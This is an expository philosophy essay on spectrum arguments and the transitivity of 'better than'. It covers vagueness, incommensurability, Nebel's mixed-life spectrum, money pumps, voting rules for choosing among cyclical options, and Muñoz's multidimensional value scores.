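Each step down the scale seems to lead to a pleasure that outdoes the one before, unless the boundary of ecstasy falls exactly there, and it is hard to believe that it falls between any particular pair of neighbours. But "outdoes" is transitive, so if every step held, a barely noticeable pleasure would outdo an ecstatic one, which is impossible because a barely noticeable pleasure is never ecstatic. This argument has the same structure as Temkin's, and it clearly fails because "ecstatic" is vague.

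According to supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, a statement containing a vague word is true if it would be true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it would be false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. Suppose ecstasy has 40 acceptable boundaries, one between each pair of neighbouring intensities from 90 down to 50. Each step in that range is then true on 39 of the 40 boundaries, so it is nearly true, and every step outside the range is true. But the steps are never all true together, because one of them is false on each boundary.

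This also explains why we can usually trust nearly true premises. If an argument relies on two of these steps, its conclusion holds on at least 38 of the 40 boundaries, but if it relies on all 40, its conclusion may hold on none.

The theory has an odd consequence. It is true that there is a last ecstatic intensity as we go down the scale, since every acceptable way of drawing the boundary gives one, but it isn't true of any particular intensity that it is the last. Thomas replies that we need some theory of vagueness anyway, so using one to explain spectrum arguments doesn't add a new problem.

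To apply the explanation to "better than", Thomas calls an intensity super if, for any pleasure at the top of the scale, some pleasure at that intensity would be better. According to the spectrum argument, the first intensity below the top is super, and if one intensity is super then so is the next one down, so even a barely noticeable intensity is super. This is a sorites argument, and every spectrum argument gives rise to one like it.

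### Replies to the vagueness view

Rachels and Parfit objected that a sorites argument relies on steps that make no difference, such as one millimetre of height, whereas each step in a spectrum argument makes things better or worse. Thomas responds that this contrast cannot matter in general, because each step in the "outdoes" series also makes a difference, and vagueness is still the source of the problem there. In the argument about "super", moreover, each step is supposed to make no difference to whether an intensity is super, which is the form Parfit thought a sorites needed.

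Temkin objects that a spectrum of pleasures runs in a different direction from the series about ecstasy. In the ecstasy series, intensity falls steadily until the pleasures are no longer ecstatic, so the only mystery is where the change happens. In the spectrum, each pleasure is supposed to be better than the one before, yet the series starts with pleasures that are better than the original and ends with one that is not. This is like making a pleasure more and more intense until it stops being ecstatic.

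Thomas answers that the change can still be gradual. Along the series, each later pleasure may count as better than the original on fewer acceptable ways of making "better" precise, until one counts as better on none. This can happen without any pleasure being determinately worse than the one before it. Temkin can insist that each is determinately better than the one before, but the vagueness view is meant to explain why it seems so.

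Christopher Knapp suggests that longer duration makes up for lower intensity only when two pains are of the same quality. On a scale from 600 (very intense) to 1 (very mild), it is indeterminate whether pains near 300 count as intense or mild, so it may also be indeterminate whether the longer of two neighbouring pains is worse. Temkin replies that even if both pains are borderline cases, the difference between them is definitely small, and that this is enough to make the longer one worse.

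"Outdoes" cannot settle this disagreement, because Thomas built a threshold into its definition, and the question is whether the badness of pain has one. Thomas claims only that no objection based on the general structure of spectrum arguments can rule out the vagueness view. There may be objections specific to value. Miriam Schoenfield argues that if moral facts are fully independent of us, any vagueness in them must belong to the world itself and not merely to our words or knowledge, and many philosophers doubt that the world can be vague. Thomas replies that moral vagueness seems common whatever we think about spectrum arguments.

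Pummer is inclined to agree with Temkin that the original pain spectrum is not a true sorites, but thinks the version that compares every pain with two years of torture is one. Even so, we need not solve it by denying the premise about small steps, since some people are willing to accept the conclusion. Vagueness makes it easier to reject Tradeoffs, but someone who already thinks that enough hangnails outweigh torture has no need to reject it.

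### Appealing to incommensurability

Perhaps some neighbouring pains in the series are incommensurable. The chain of comparisons would then have gaps, and we could no longer use transitivity to rank torture against hangnails.

Handfield has shown that one pair of incommensurable neighbours is not enough. Suppose that pains K and L are the only such pair, and that every other pain is worse than the one before it. K is then at least as bad as the torture, which is worse than the hangnail, which is at least as bad as L. By transitivity K is worse than L, so the two are not incommensurable. With two or more such pairs, this argument fails.

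The gaps also have to persist however much we lengthen the pains. If K and L were incommensurable only because L did not last long enough, we could extend L until it was worse and then continue down the series. *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments* (Handfield and Rabinowicz 2018) calls a gap that persists through any such extension radical incommensurability. Handfield and Rabinowicz argue that responses based on vagueness need indeterminacy that also persists at any length, and they consider this a significant drawback of both approaches. According to Andersson, they admit they have no firm intuitions about whether a large enough difference in duration must eventually overcome vagueness about intensity. He adds that any solution to a spectrum argument will involve the remaining surprise.

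Parfit used incommensurability, which he called imprecise equality, to resist the Continuum Argument. He once suggested that an increase in the number of people could never outweigh even a slight loss in the quality of their lives. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, find this too strong because it implies that taking one second of pleasure from each excellent life would not be an improvement even if it allowed millions more people to live such lives. They also ask why, if neighbouring populations are incommensurable, almost everyone judges the larger one to be better. By contrast, people hesitate or disagree when they compare Einstein's genius with Bach's.

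### When "almost better" forms a cycle

Hájek and Rabinowicz answer that incommensurability comes in degrees. There are often several reasonable ways to weigh quality against quantity, and each produces its own ranking. They count one option as better than another only if every permissible ranking puts it higher. If nearly all do, the option is "almost better", which people may easily mistake for better.

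They illustrate the idea with four groups of people who spend their lives listening to music by Bach, Strauss, the saxophonist Kenny G or a local army band. Each group is much larger than the one before, but hears slightly worse music. The rankings agree that more listeners can make up for a slight decline in quality, except at the point where music turns into muzak. They disagree about where that point is:

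| Place | Only the army band plays muzak | Muzak starts with Kenny G | Muzak starts with Strauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| Second | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| Third | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| Worst | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Two of the three rankings place Strauss above Bach, two place Kenny G above Strauss, and two place the army band above Kenny G. Yet all three place Bach above the army band. If two thirds is enough for "almost better", then in the order Bach, Strauss, Kenny G, army band, each is almost better than the one before, but the last is worse than the first.

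The relation can also form a cycle. Without the army band, two rankings place Strauss above Bach, two place Kenny G above Strauss, and two place Bach above Kenny G. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which majority voting produces a cycle even though each voter's ranking is transitive.

The same problem arises with standards higher than two-thirds. If we extend the pattern to *n* options, each is above its predecessor in (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1) of the rankings, which is 99 percent for 101 options, but the last is still below the first in all of them. "Better" itself remains transitive, because if A is above B and B is above C in every ranking, then A is above C in every ranking.

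This explains why the steps are so convincing without making them all true. But Hájek and Rabinowicz also show that if each permissible ranking is complete and transitive, each must contain a threshold at which no increase in numbers makes up for a slight loss of quality. Every permissible ranking is therefore hypersensitive in Pummer's sense, although on this model no single threshold is the correct one. Pummer considers incommensurability only slightly more plausible than letting a small difference in intensity outweigh any difference in duration.

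The same three rankings could also represent different ways of making "better" precise, in which case "almost better" would mean "almost determinately better". Hájek and Rabinowicz prefer incommensurability because they think people may reasonably weigh quality and numbers differently, but they accept that vagueness could play a similar role.

### The dominance argument against incommensurability

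Incommensurable options also cause trouble once we consider risk. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, show this with the lives of an artist and a banker. Suppose that the two lives are incommensurable, and remain so if the artist's life gets slightly better. A coin toss will decide the lives of two people, and we can choose between two lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
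| Lottery 1 | Person 1 is an artist, person 2 a banker | Person 1 is a banker, person 2 an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are slightly better-off artists | Both are bankers |

In the first lottery, each person has an even chance of life as a banker or as an artist. The second lottery offers the same chances, but the artist's life would be slightly better than in the first. The second lottery therefore seems better for both people, and so better overall.

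But neither outcome of the second lottery is better than either outcome of the first, because two bankers are incommensurable with an artist and a banker, and so are two slightly better-off artists. Under what Tarsney and colleagues call Negative Dominance, one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. By this principle, the second lottery is not better. If we also accept that what is better for everyone is better overall, we have to deny that the two lives are incommensurable. The same reasoning works for lives that contain neighbouring pains from a spectrum, if those pains are incommensurable.

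Someone could deny that the second lottery is better overall, but equality would not support that denial in this example. Both outcomes of the second lottery are perfectly equal, so equality would strengthen the case for it even for an egalitarian who cares more about how equal people's lives turn out to be than about how equal their chances were.

Tarsney and colleagues think a defender of incommensurability would more naturally reject Negative Dominance. On any complete ranking, the artist's life is either at least as good as the banker's or worse. If it is at least as good, two better-off artists are better than an artist and a banker. If it is worse, two bankers are better than an artist and a banker. So on every complete ranking, some outcome of the second lottery is better than the outcomes of the first, though which one depends on the ranking.

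This reply suits Hájek and Rabinowicz particularly well, since they define "better" by agreement among permissible rankings. It is harder to use for the several philosophers who defend incommensurability and also accept a stronger version of Negative Dominance as a guide to risky choices. The argument is also somewhat weaker because its two main principles can conflict when a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes, even if all the outcomes are comparable. At least one of the principles must therefore have exceptions.

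### Giving up transitivity

Giving up transitivity lets us keep every judgment in the original series. Each slightly milder pain can be worse than the one before because it lasts much longer, and torture can still be worse than any number of hangnails. Every other response requires rejecting something that seemed obvious about particular pains. Temkin, who has not settled on giving up transitivity, thinks that trying to reconcile transitivity with our other deeply held views while giving up little or nothing is "a fool's quest".

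The Essentially Comparative View would help explain how transitivity could fail, but Handfield argues that, on its most plausible interpretations, the view is not enough to show that transitivity does fail. Giving up transitivity also does not avoid hypersensitivity altogether, because the break that Pummer identified remains.

Nebel argues that they also have to give up something more basic than transitivity. His example is a spectrum of 26 lives that combine pleasure and pain. At each step the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, while the pain becomes slightly less intense but lasts twice as long. Apart from these experiences, the lives are neither good nor bad. Five of them are:

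| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mild, for about 101 million years | Agony, for 1 year |
| B | Slightly more intense, for about 50 million years | Slightly less intense, for 2 years |
| M | Moderate, for 24,576 years | Moderate, for 4,096 years |
| Y | Almost ecstatic, for 6 years | Mild, for about 17 million years |
| Z | Ecstatic, for 3 years | Even milder, for about 34 million years |

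Each life seems much worse than the one before, because it has far less time in pleasure and far more in pain. But someone who thinks that no amount of mild pain is as bad as agony, and no amount of mild pleasure as good as ecstasy, will judge A bad and Z good, and so Z better than A.

If we move back through the series from Z to A, each step takes us to a life that is supposed to be better. Z is good and A is not, so at some step we must move from a good life to a supposedly better one that is not good.

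Nebel considers this impossible. His argument assumes only that anything better than something good is good, and that anything worse than something bad is bad. It does not assume transitivity. The exact durations are not essential, so someone who thinks three years of ecstasy are too few can imagine more.

### Replies to Nebel

Nebel compares "good" with other adjectives that come in degrees. Anyone taller than a tall person is also tall, if we apply the same standard to both. Temkin doubts that every adjective works like this. He imagines a series of heads in which each has many more hairs than the one before, but the hairs are spread slightly less evenly. Each head seems hairier than the one before, but the final head has a six-inch bald spot and so counts as bald. Temkin suggests that we use different criteria for "hairy" and "hairier than", so a head could be hairier than a hairy one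 without being hairy.

Nebel finds it hard to believe that extra hairs could make one head hairier than another yet be irrelevant to whether that head is hairy. The example also looks like an ordinary case of vagueness. A defender of transitivity can say that at some indeterminate point, adding hairs no longer makes up for a less even distribution.

Nebel's other argument concerns reasons and does not depend on how adjectives work. If something good could be worse than something not good, then on Temkin's definition of "better" we might have most reason to want outcome A, to prefer outcome B to A, and not to want B. Nebel doubts that anyone could have this combination of attitudes, let alone have good reason to.

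Another reply is that things are good or bad only from a particular point of view. The philosopher Robert Adams gave the example of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. Before then, there was reason to hope, for her sake, that she would keep them. Looking back on the life and projects she came to value, it could be reasonable for her not to wish that things had gone differently. If our point of view shifts as we move along the spectrum, a life could be good from one point of view and not from another, without violating Nebel's principles.

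Nebel responds by fixing a single point of view, that of someone deciding whether to bring into existence a person who might have any of the lives in the series. Each life still seems worse than the one before, Z still seems better than A, and some lives still seem good and others bad. The conflict therefore arises again, as we would expect if the original cycle did not depend on changing alternatives.

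Someone who follows Broome can still accept Nebel's conclusion as one more failure of transitivity, but this undermines a rule that a person with cyclical judgments might hope to rely on, which is to avoid bad options whenever good ones are available. If something good can be worse than something that isn't good, following this rule may mean choosing the worse option.

### Mixed lives and the other responses

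Nebel also uses his mixed spectrum to argue against incommensurability. Suppose each life is either worse than the one before or incommensurable with it. If a bad life must be worse than any comparable life that is not bad, then B must be bad, since otherwise it would be better than A. The same reasoning applies at every step, so Z must be bad too.

A defender of incommensurability can resist this by denying that every life has a definite place above or below neutral. Suppose every permissible ranking puts one life slightly below neutral, while most put another life far below neutral and a few put it above neutral. The first life is bad, and the second is neither bad nor good. Yet the first is not worse than the second, because most rankings put the first higher. Nebel's strengthened principle rules out such cases, but someone who thinks reasonable rankings can differ has reason to allow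 them.

Nebel tentatively favours vagueness. In the mixed spectrum, it seems that no single step could turn a bad life into one that is not bad. Similarly, a slight rise in blood sugar does not seem enough to make a healthy person unhealthy if another aspect of their health greatly improves. But someone who keeps making this trade will eventually have dangerously high blood sugar and no longer be healthy. If we reject the claim that no single step could turn a bad mixed life into one that is not bad, we can likewise reject the claim that each pain in the original series is worse than the one before.

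In *The Costs of Transitivity*, Kagan is mostly inclined to keep transitivity but is still troubled by one example involving infinity. The responses based on thresholds, vagueness and "almost better" all locate the problem in a long series of small steps, so they would not resolve a conflict between infinite outcomes that did not depend on such a series. Someone could therefore use them to answer spectrum arguments and still be unsure about transitivity.

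*Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* examines one of these cases and gives a different reason to think that spectra are a weaker threat than they seem. There are several ways to decide which option in a spectrum is best overall, and none of them depends on whether we accept transitivity.

Not every cycle needs the same response. Someone might accept that enough mild pain in one life is worse than a short period of agony, and still think that no number of people with headaches outweighs a death. Thomas likewise leaves open whether vagueness explains some spectrum arguments better than others.

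| Response | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept that enough hangnails outweigh torture | Transitivity and every small step | Someone should choose torture to avoid a long enough hangnail |
| Deny that more time always compensates | Transitivity and the judgment that torture is worse | A barely perceptible difference can outweigh any length of time |
| Appeal to vagueness | Transitivity, with every step at least nearly true | There is still a break, though with no exact location, and it must persist at any duration |
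| Appeal to incommensurability | Transitivity, with some steps only "almost" true | It needs at least two persistent gaps and conflicts with plausible principles about risk |
| Give up transitivity | Every judgment about the original pains | Something good can be worse than something not good, and there is still a break in comparisons with torture |

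## Choosing when every option is worse than another

Someone who keeps a cycle of judgments, after ruling out that they rest on different comparison sets, still has to choose. Temkin's car buyer, who keeps the winner of each comparison, can no longer rely on that method if A is better than B, B than C, and C than A. As Temkin points out, there is then no more reason to discard B for being worse than A than to discard A for being worse than C. The three possible orders give three different results:

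| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A and C | C |
| B and C | B | B and A | A |
| C and A | C | C and B | B |

The car left out of the first comparison always wins. A dealer who knew the buyer's judgments could sell any of the three by showing it last. The buyer would probably not notice, because they never compare the car they choose with the one they rejected first, which they would have judged better.

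A careful buyer can look for this problem by comparing the final choice with every car it has not yet been compared with. With seven cars, that takes at most five more comparisons. If the final choice wins them all, a cycle among the other cars doesn't matter. If it loses one, the buyer has found a cycle.

### A money pump with prices

The best-known argument against cyclical preferences is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes introduced in 1955. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells their example. A dean has offered an academic a full professorship at $5,000. The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because that job pays much more. But they prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each time they gain prestige for only slightly less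 money. The dean charges $20 for each exchange:

| Contract given up | Contract received | Reason for accepting | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Assistant | $1,000 more in salary | $20 |
| Assistant | Associate | More prestige for $500 less | $40 |
| Associate | Full | More prestige for $500 less | $60 |

The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

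The money pump works only if the academic is willing to pay for each exchange, keeps the same preferences throughout, and treats every offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that a single payment is enough. If the first two exchanges are free and only the third costs $20, the academic still pays for a contract they could have kept. Gustafsson also argues that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so would pay some sum, however small, to get it.

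Foresight is a bigger obstacle for the dean. Suppose the academic knows that all three offers are coming and that only the last costs money. They can predict that they would accept the last one, so exchanging the assistant professorship for the associate one would leave them with the full professorship minus $20, which they like less than the assistant professorship. They therefore accept the first exchange, refuse the second, and stop there, having paid nothing.

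### Pumps that work despite foresight

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, showed that a persistent exploiter can overcome this defence. The dean still has three offers, but now repeats any that the academic refuses. Refusing to exchange the assistant professorship for the associate one no longer helps, because the academic would accept the same offer the next time. The academic's choice is therefore between ending up with the associate professorship and paying $20 for the full one, and they prefer to pay.

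This version's weakness is that the academic must predict what they would do after making an irrational choice. Someone who had just chosen irrationally might reasonably stop trusting their own judgment, and the predictions would then fail.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by putting the payment first. The academic holds the full professorship, and the dean announces three offers, any of which ends the dealings if accepted:

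1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Exchange it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. Exchange it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

If the academic reached the third offer, they would accept it. At the second offer, they would therefore be choosing between the associate professorship now and the assistant professorship later, and would take the associate professorship. So at the first offer, they are choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. They pay the $20, although they could have had the same contract without paying if they had refused all three offers.

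This argument does not depend on what the academic would do after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer is rational. The academic then has no reason to distrust themselves when the second offer comes, and they accept it. But they end up as an associate professor, which they like less than paying $20 to be a full professor, so refusing the first offer was not rational after all.

With a longer list of offers, the dean could charge more than a million dollars at the start. This requires the academic to prefer each contract to the next in the cycle even when the preferred contract costs one cent more, however much both cost.

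The academic could still avoid exploitation by planning to refuse all three offers and sticking to the plan. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how this might work and rejects them all. On the simplest, the academic refuses the third offer while still preferring the assistant professorship. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the preference already reflects everything the academic cares about, including any value in keeping to plans. On another account, adopting the plan changes the academic's preferences. But if the academic has to change their preferences to avoid exploitation, the original preferences still look irrational.

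### Whether exploitation shows a judgment to be false

Gustafsson thinks it is enough for his argument that a money pump is possible, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. He does not claim that people with cyclical preferences are likely to meet an exploiter. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar point about people who would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. In a passage quoted in Levy (2014), *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Lewis says the trouble is that such people hold contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, not that they are in danger of being cheated.

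Even if Gustafsson is right about preferences, drawing a conclusion about value requires assuming that a rational person always prefers the better option. Without that assumption, someone can judge that C is better than A and still decline to trade A for C. Kraut recommends something like this: a person with cyclical judgments should avoid the money pump and accept that every option has a better alternative. Kraut adds that good practical reasons for disliking cycles of betterness do not show that such cycles are impossible.

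Being open to exploitation does not usually discredit a value. A kidnapper can exploit a parent's love for a child, but nobody concludes that the parent loves the child too much. A defender of the money pump can reply that the kidnapper has to threaten something the parent values, whereas the dean only makes offers and returns the same contract at the end. The academic accepts a series of apparent improvements and ends up with something plainly worse than what they started with.

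That is a real drawback, but anyone who gives up transitivity has already accepted it. If the full professorship minus $20 is better than the associate one, the associate one better than the assistant one, and the assistant one better than the full professorship at no charge, then a series of improvements can lead to something worse. The pump shows how much money someone could lose by acting on each judgment separately, but it gives a person who already doubts transitivity little new reason to accept it.

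### Signing one of three contracts

The money pump can also distract from a deeper problem. Suppose the dean asks the academic to sign one of the three contracts. There are no trades, so nobody can exploit the academic, and foresight doesn't help. Whichever contract they sign, they prefer another they could have signed. Gustafsson presented this version in 2013 and argued that it reveals what is wrong with cyclical preferences.

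Levy objects that people's preferences between pairs do not determine what they prefer when all three options are available, but this helps only people whose judgments change with the comparison set. Levy's other suggestion, that the academic could pick a contract at random, is more useful for everyone else. One can still choose when the options form a cycle, although there will be an objection to any choice.

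Kraut thinks we can live with a cycle, in which every option is worse than another. We are used to choosing between equally good options, where none is better than all the others, and some of those choices are agonizing. Kraut admits that a cycle is somewhat worse, because we have to turn down a better option rather than an equally good one.

In his reply to Horta, Temkin compares the situation to a moral dilemma. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis will murder one of Sophie's two children if she saves the other, and both if she does nothing. Some philosophers think that she acts wrongly whichever child she saves, because she still has reasons to save the other, but they also think she has strong reason not to let both die. Similarly, someone facing a cycle may be unable to avoid every objection but can avoid an option that is worse than everything in the cycle.

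### Second-best criteria and voting rules

Kraut suggests looking for a second-best criterion. Suppose someone has to buy one of the three baseball teams that beat one another in a cycle. The buyer may think that winning games is the best measure of merit, but since that measure doesn't single out a team, the buyer can choose the one that scores the most runs. An employer whose best criteria rank three candidates in a cycle can likewise use a simpler test.

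The weakness of this approach is that the choice of criterion may decide the result. Counting runs scored would probably favour B, which has the best batting, while counting runs conceded would probably favour A, which has the best pitching. A buyer who already likes one team can find a criterion to justify buying it, so it is safer to choose the criterion before finding out which team it favours.

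Another approach comes from voting theorists, who have developed rules for selecting from the cycles that majority voting can produce, using only the comparisons between pairs. In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath defends treating all the options in the top cycle as if they were equally good and picking any of them. When no two options tie, the top cycle is the smallest group in which every member beats everything outside it. If the dean also offered a lectureship that the academic liked less than any of the three professorships, it would fall outside the top cycle, so the academic should not take it. Jitendranath concludes that a cycle, unlike a set of options we cannot compare, still allows a rationally justified choice.

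Gustafsson discusses a stricter rule, which excludes an option X if some other option is preferred both to X and to everything X is preferred to. Voting theorists call the remaining options the uncovered set.

The two rules give different results if we add the option of paying $20 to keep the full professorship. The academic prefers this option to the associate professorship, the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, and the assistant professorship to the free full professorship. Paying therefore belongs to the top cycle, and Jitendranath's rule permits the academic to waste $20. The stricter rule forbids it because the academic prefers the free full professorship both to paying for it and to the associate professorship, the only option that paying beats. It still permits any of the three contracts at no charge.

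However, the stricter rule does not protect someone who reapplies it at every step. In the money pump where only the last exchange costs money, the rule permits the academic to set out to get the associate professorship. Once they have it, the free full professorship is no longer available, and the rule requires them to pay $20 for a full professorship. They are safe only if they apply the rule to the whole list of options at the start and keep to the result.

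### Picking one pain from a spectrum

Horta argues that choosing from a spectrum is just as hard whether or not we accept transitivity. His spectrum has 26 pains, from A, a year of terrible torture, to Z, a mild pain that lasts much longer than a human life. Someone who gives up transitivity can say that each pain is better than the next and that Z is better than A. But this does not settle which of the 26 to choose. Horta considers six ways to decide:

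| Basis for choosing | Pain chosen |
|---|---|
| The shortest duration | A |
| The lowest intensity | Z |
| Expected utility theory | A |
| A limit on how intense or how long a pain may be | One in the middle, such as M |
| The strongest preference over the next pain in the cycle | Z |
| A special preference for one pain, with no further reason | Any, such as G |

According to Horta, none of these methods becomes easier to defend if we give up transitivity. Choosing M, for example, means treating it as better than both L and N, which is odd because the reasons for preferring M to N seem to support preferring L to M equally well. This problem arises whether or not we accept transitivity. Opponents of transitivity also cannot use expected utility theory as it stands. They have trouble with the fifth method too, because without a ranking it is unclear why A should count as the pain that comes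 after Z, and because the preference for Y over A is even stronger. The one answer that only they can give is that there is no fact about which pain is best, and Horta thinks this abandons the problem instead of solving it.

Horta is right that the choice is hard for both defenders and opponents of transitivity because the two Standard Views conflict. But it is no longer equally hard once a defender decides which judgment to give up. For instance, a defender who accepts that enough mild pain is worse than torture should choose A. An opponent who keeps every judgment has no ranking to choose by, and needs a separate rule.

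Such a rule can still provide some guidance. Suppose a shorter spectrum has ten pains, from torture (pain 1) to a very mild pain (pain 10). Each pain is better than the next two, which are only slightly milder but last much longer, and worse than any pain three or more steps milder. All ten belong to the top cycle, so Jitendranath's rule permits choosing the torture. The stricter rule excludes it because pain 10 is better than pain 1 and also better than pains 2 and 3, the only pains that pain 1 beats. It excludes pains 2 to 5 for similar reasons, which leaves the five mildest. The stricter rule therefore uses all the judgments that formed the cycle and still avoids the result that most people find unacceptable.

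Temkin largely agrees with Horta that rejecting transitivity would not help anyone choose from a spectrum, but denies that this is evidence for transitivity. We may want a method that always identifies the best outcome, but sadly, there may not be one. If there isn't, Temkin thinks finding that out is an important advance.

### Acting on something other than betterness

Temkin also suggests that people facing a cycle might have to rely on other kinds of moral reason, such as duties, caring relationships or virtues. When he first taught these arguments, a student, Carl Hoefer, welcomed them because they seemed to vindicate moral philosophers who put character or duty ahead of producing the best outcome.

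Temkin is less confident that this avoids the problem. He reports that Morten Dahlback sketched an argument that duties and virtues give rise to their own spectra, and that the two of them refined it into a version that Temkin finds compelling. Such a spectrum might involve promises. Breaking one solemn promise may seem less wrong than breaking ten slightly less solemn ones, and so on down to a vast number of trivial promises, yet breaking the solemn one may still seem worse than breaking all the trivial ones.

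A simpler rule is to keep what one already has, as Handfield recommends for incommensurable options in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. Someone whose rankings form a cycle could use this rule to defeat the dean, but they would be keeping the full professorship while believing that the assistant one is better. Their choice would also depend on where they started, so three people with the same values but different contracts would each keep their own. Drawing lots avoids this dependence, but the person would still believe that another option is better than the one selected.

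### Temkin's fireplace

Temkin's choice of a fireplace is a more ordinary test. If a builder had offered him the single-sided fireplace for $800 and then the upgrade to the double-sided one for $1,100, he would have accepted both offers and ended up with an outcome he thought worse than having no fireplace.

Temkin reports that he went around and around among the options, "unable to rationally resolve" the choice. He now attributes this to the actual values of the options rather than his own indecision. Kraut finds it much easier to believe that Temkin lacked information.

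Some invented figures show how uncertainty alone could produce the cycle. Suppose an evening by the fire is worth $6 to Temkin. When he imagines sitting by it, he expects 200 evenings in the den and, with the double-sided fireplace, another 60 in the study. When he thinks about spending $1,100, he remembers how seldom he lights fires and halves both estimates. After subtracting the price, the options are worth:

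| Option | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No fireplace | $0 | $0 |
| Single-sided | $400 | −$200 |
| Double-sided | $460 | −$320 |

He will make the same three judgments as Temkin if he uses the higher estimate to compare the single-sided fireplace with the other two options, and the lower estimate to compare the double-sided fireplace with none. If he uses the same estimate throughout, the cycle disappears, and the best option is the double-sided fireplace on the higher estimate or no fireplace on the lower.

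We do not know whether Temkin's judgments arose this way, but he could check by settling his estimates first and then comparing the options again. Kraut thinks it is reasonable to respond to an apparent cycle by examining the options until one can rank them transitively. He also observes that if Temkin had just chosen an option, probably no one would have accused him of failing to see that every option was worse than another.

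If the cycle remained, the voting rules would not help, because they permit all three options, but a second-best criterion would. Temkin could decide how much he can comfortably afford before thinking about fireplaces. A limit of $1,000 would exclude the double-sided one, leaving the single-sided one, which he already thinks is better than none.

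## Scoring futures shaped by AI along separate dimensions

Someone comparing long-run futures shaped by AI may care about how well people live, how free they are and how fairly institutions treat them, and could score each future in each respect before deciding which is better overall. If an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, as the Internal Aspects View holds, these scores don't change with the alternatives. Muñoz shows that fixed scores are not enough to avoid cycles.

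### Three conditions for transitivity

Muñoz identifies three conditions that together guarantee transitivity:

1. One outcome is better than another if and only if its value is higher.
2. An outcome's value stays the same whatever we compare it with.
3. Values lie on a single line, so we can give higher values greater numbers.

These conditions give each outcome a single fixed score, so transitivity follows from arithmetic. Without the third condition, an outcome's value could be a list of numbers, one for each way of being good. We would then need a rule for deciding which of two lists is higher, and the first two conditions don't prevent that rule from producing a cycle. Temkin had doubted that anyone could develop a coherent view on which fixed values form cycles, and Muñoz's lists are an answer to that doubt.

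Temkin's first article on transitivity contains a similar case, which Muñoz retells. Die A has the faces 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2. Die B has 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, and die C has 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3. Two dice can land in 36 ways. A beats B in 18 of them and loses in 15, B beats C in 14 and loses in 13, and C beats A in 18 and loses in 15. "Will probably beat" therefore forms a cycle, even though the odds depend only on the faces, which never change.

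### Height, mass and a hundred populations

Handfield's invented relation "more ertnog than" works with only two numbers per object. One object is more ertnog than another if it is at least two inches taller. If their heights differ by less than two inches, the one with more mass is more ertnog. Muñoz supplies these measurements:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height (inches) | 11 | 12 | 13 |
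| Mass (pounds) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because in each pair the heights are close and the first has more mass. But C is two inches taller than A, so C is more ertnog than A.

Muñoz uses the same structure to model a spectrum argument about populations. There are a hundred populations, P1 to P100, and each one after P1 has ten times as many people as the one before, with lives one unit worse. Everyone within a population is equally well off, and nobody exists in more than one population.

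| Population | People | Quality of each life | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10<sup>11</sup> | 100 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| P2 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 99 | 9.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| P50 | 10<sup>60</sup> | 51 | 5.1 × 10<sup>61</sup> |
| P100 | 10<sup>110</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>110</sup> |

Each population gets two fixed scores, its average and its total well-being. If the averages differ by at least 99, the population with the higher average is better. Otherwise the one with the higher total is better. (Muñoz requires a difference of more than 99, but P1 and P100 differ by exactly 99, so his wording leaves that pair unranked.) P50 is better than P1, and P100 is better than P50, because each has the higher total. But P1 is better than P100 because its average is 99 higher.

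The model is more plausible than the dice as an account of value, since many people think quantity matters most when lives are similar and quality matters most when they are very different. Tversky's imaginary employer, who looks at experience only when two candidates' test scores are close, chooses the same way. Muñoz also suggests that cost and comfort could play these roles in Temkin's choice of a fireplace.

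But the threshold brings back the problem Pummer identified. P99 is better than P1 but P100 is not, even though lives in P99 and P100 differ by only one unit and P100 has ten times as many people as P99. Lowering the threshold to 50 only moves this change to between P50 and P51. Muñoz calls these rules simplistic and allows that the real threshold may be vague, but the cycle does not depend on vagueness.

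### Whether fixed scores make comparative value unnecessary

Muñoz tentatively proposes that fixed scores, combined in a complicated way, could explain every alleged failure of transitivity, so that we would never need the Essentially Comparative View. His main argument is that a theory of value should have exactly one dimension for each distinct way things can be good. P100's enormous total is one way it is good, even when we compare it with P1. A comparative theory that left the total out of P100's value in that comparison would have to deny this. Muñoz instead keeps the total in P100's score and lets the difference in quality override it.

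The translation also works in reverse. Given any ranking of pairs that comes from fixed lists of scores, we can assign the better outcome in each pair a value of 1 and the worse a value of 0, relative to that pair. This comparative theory yields the same ranking with a single number for each outcome in a pair. So being able to redescribe a cycle with fixed scores is no reason to think that the fixed scores are what matter. To support that conclusion, Muñoz needs his further claim about distinct ways of being good.

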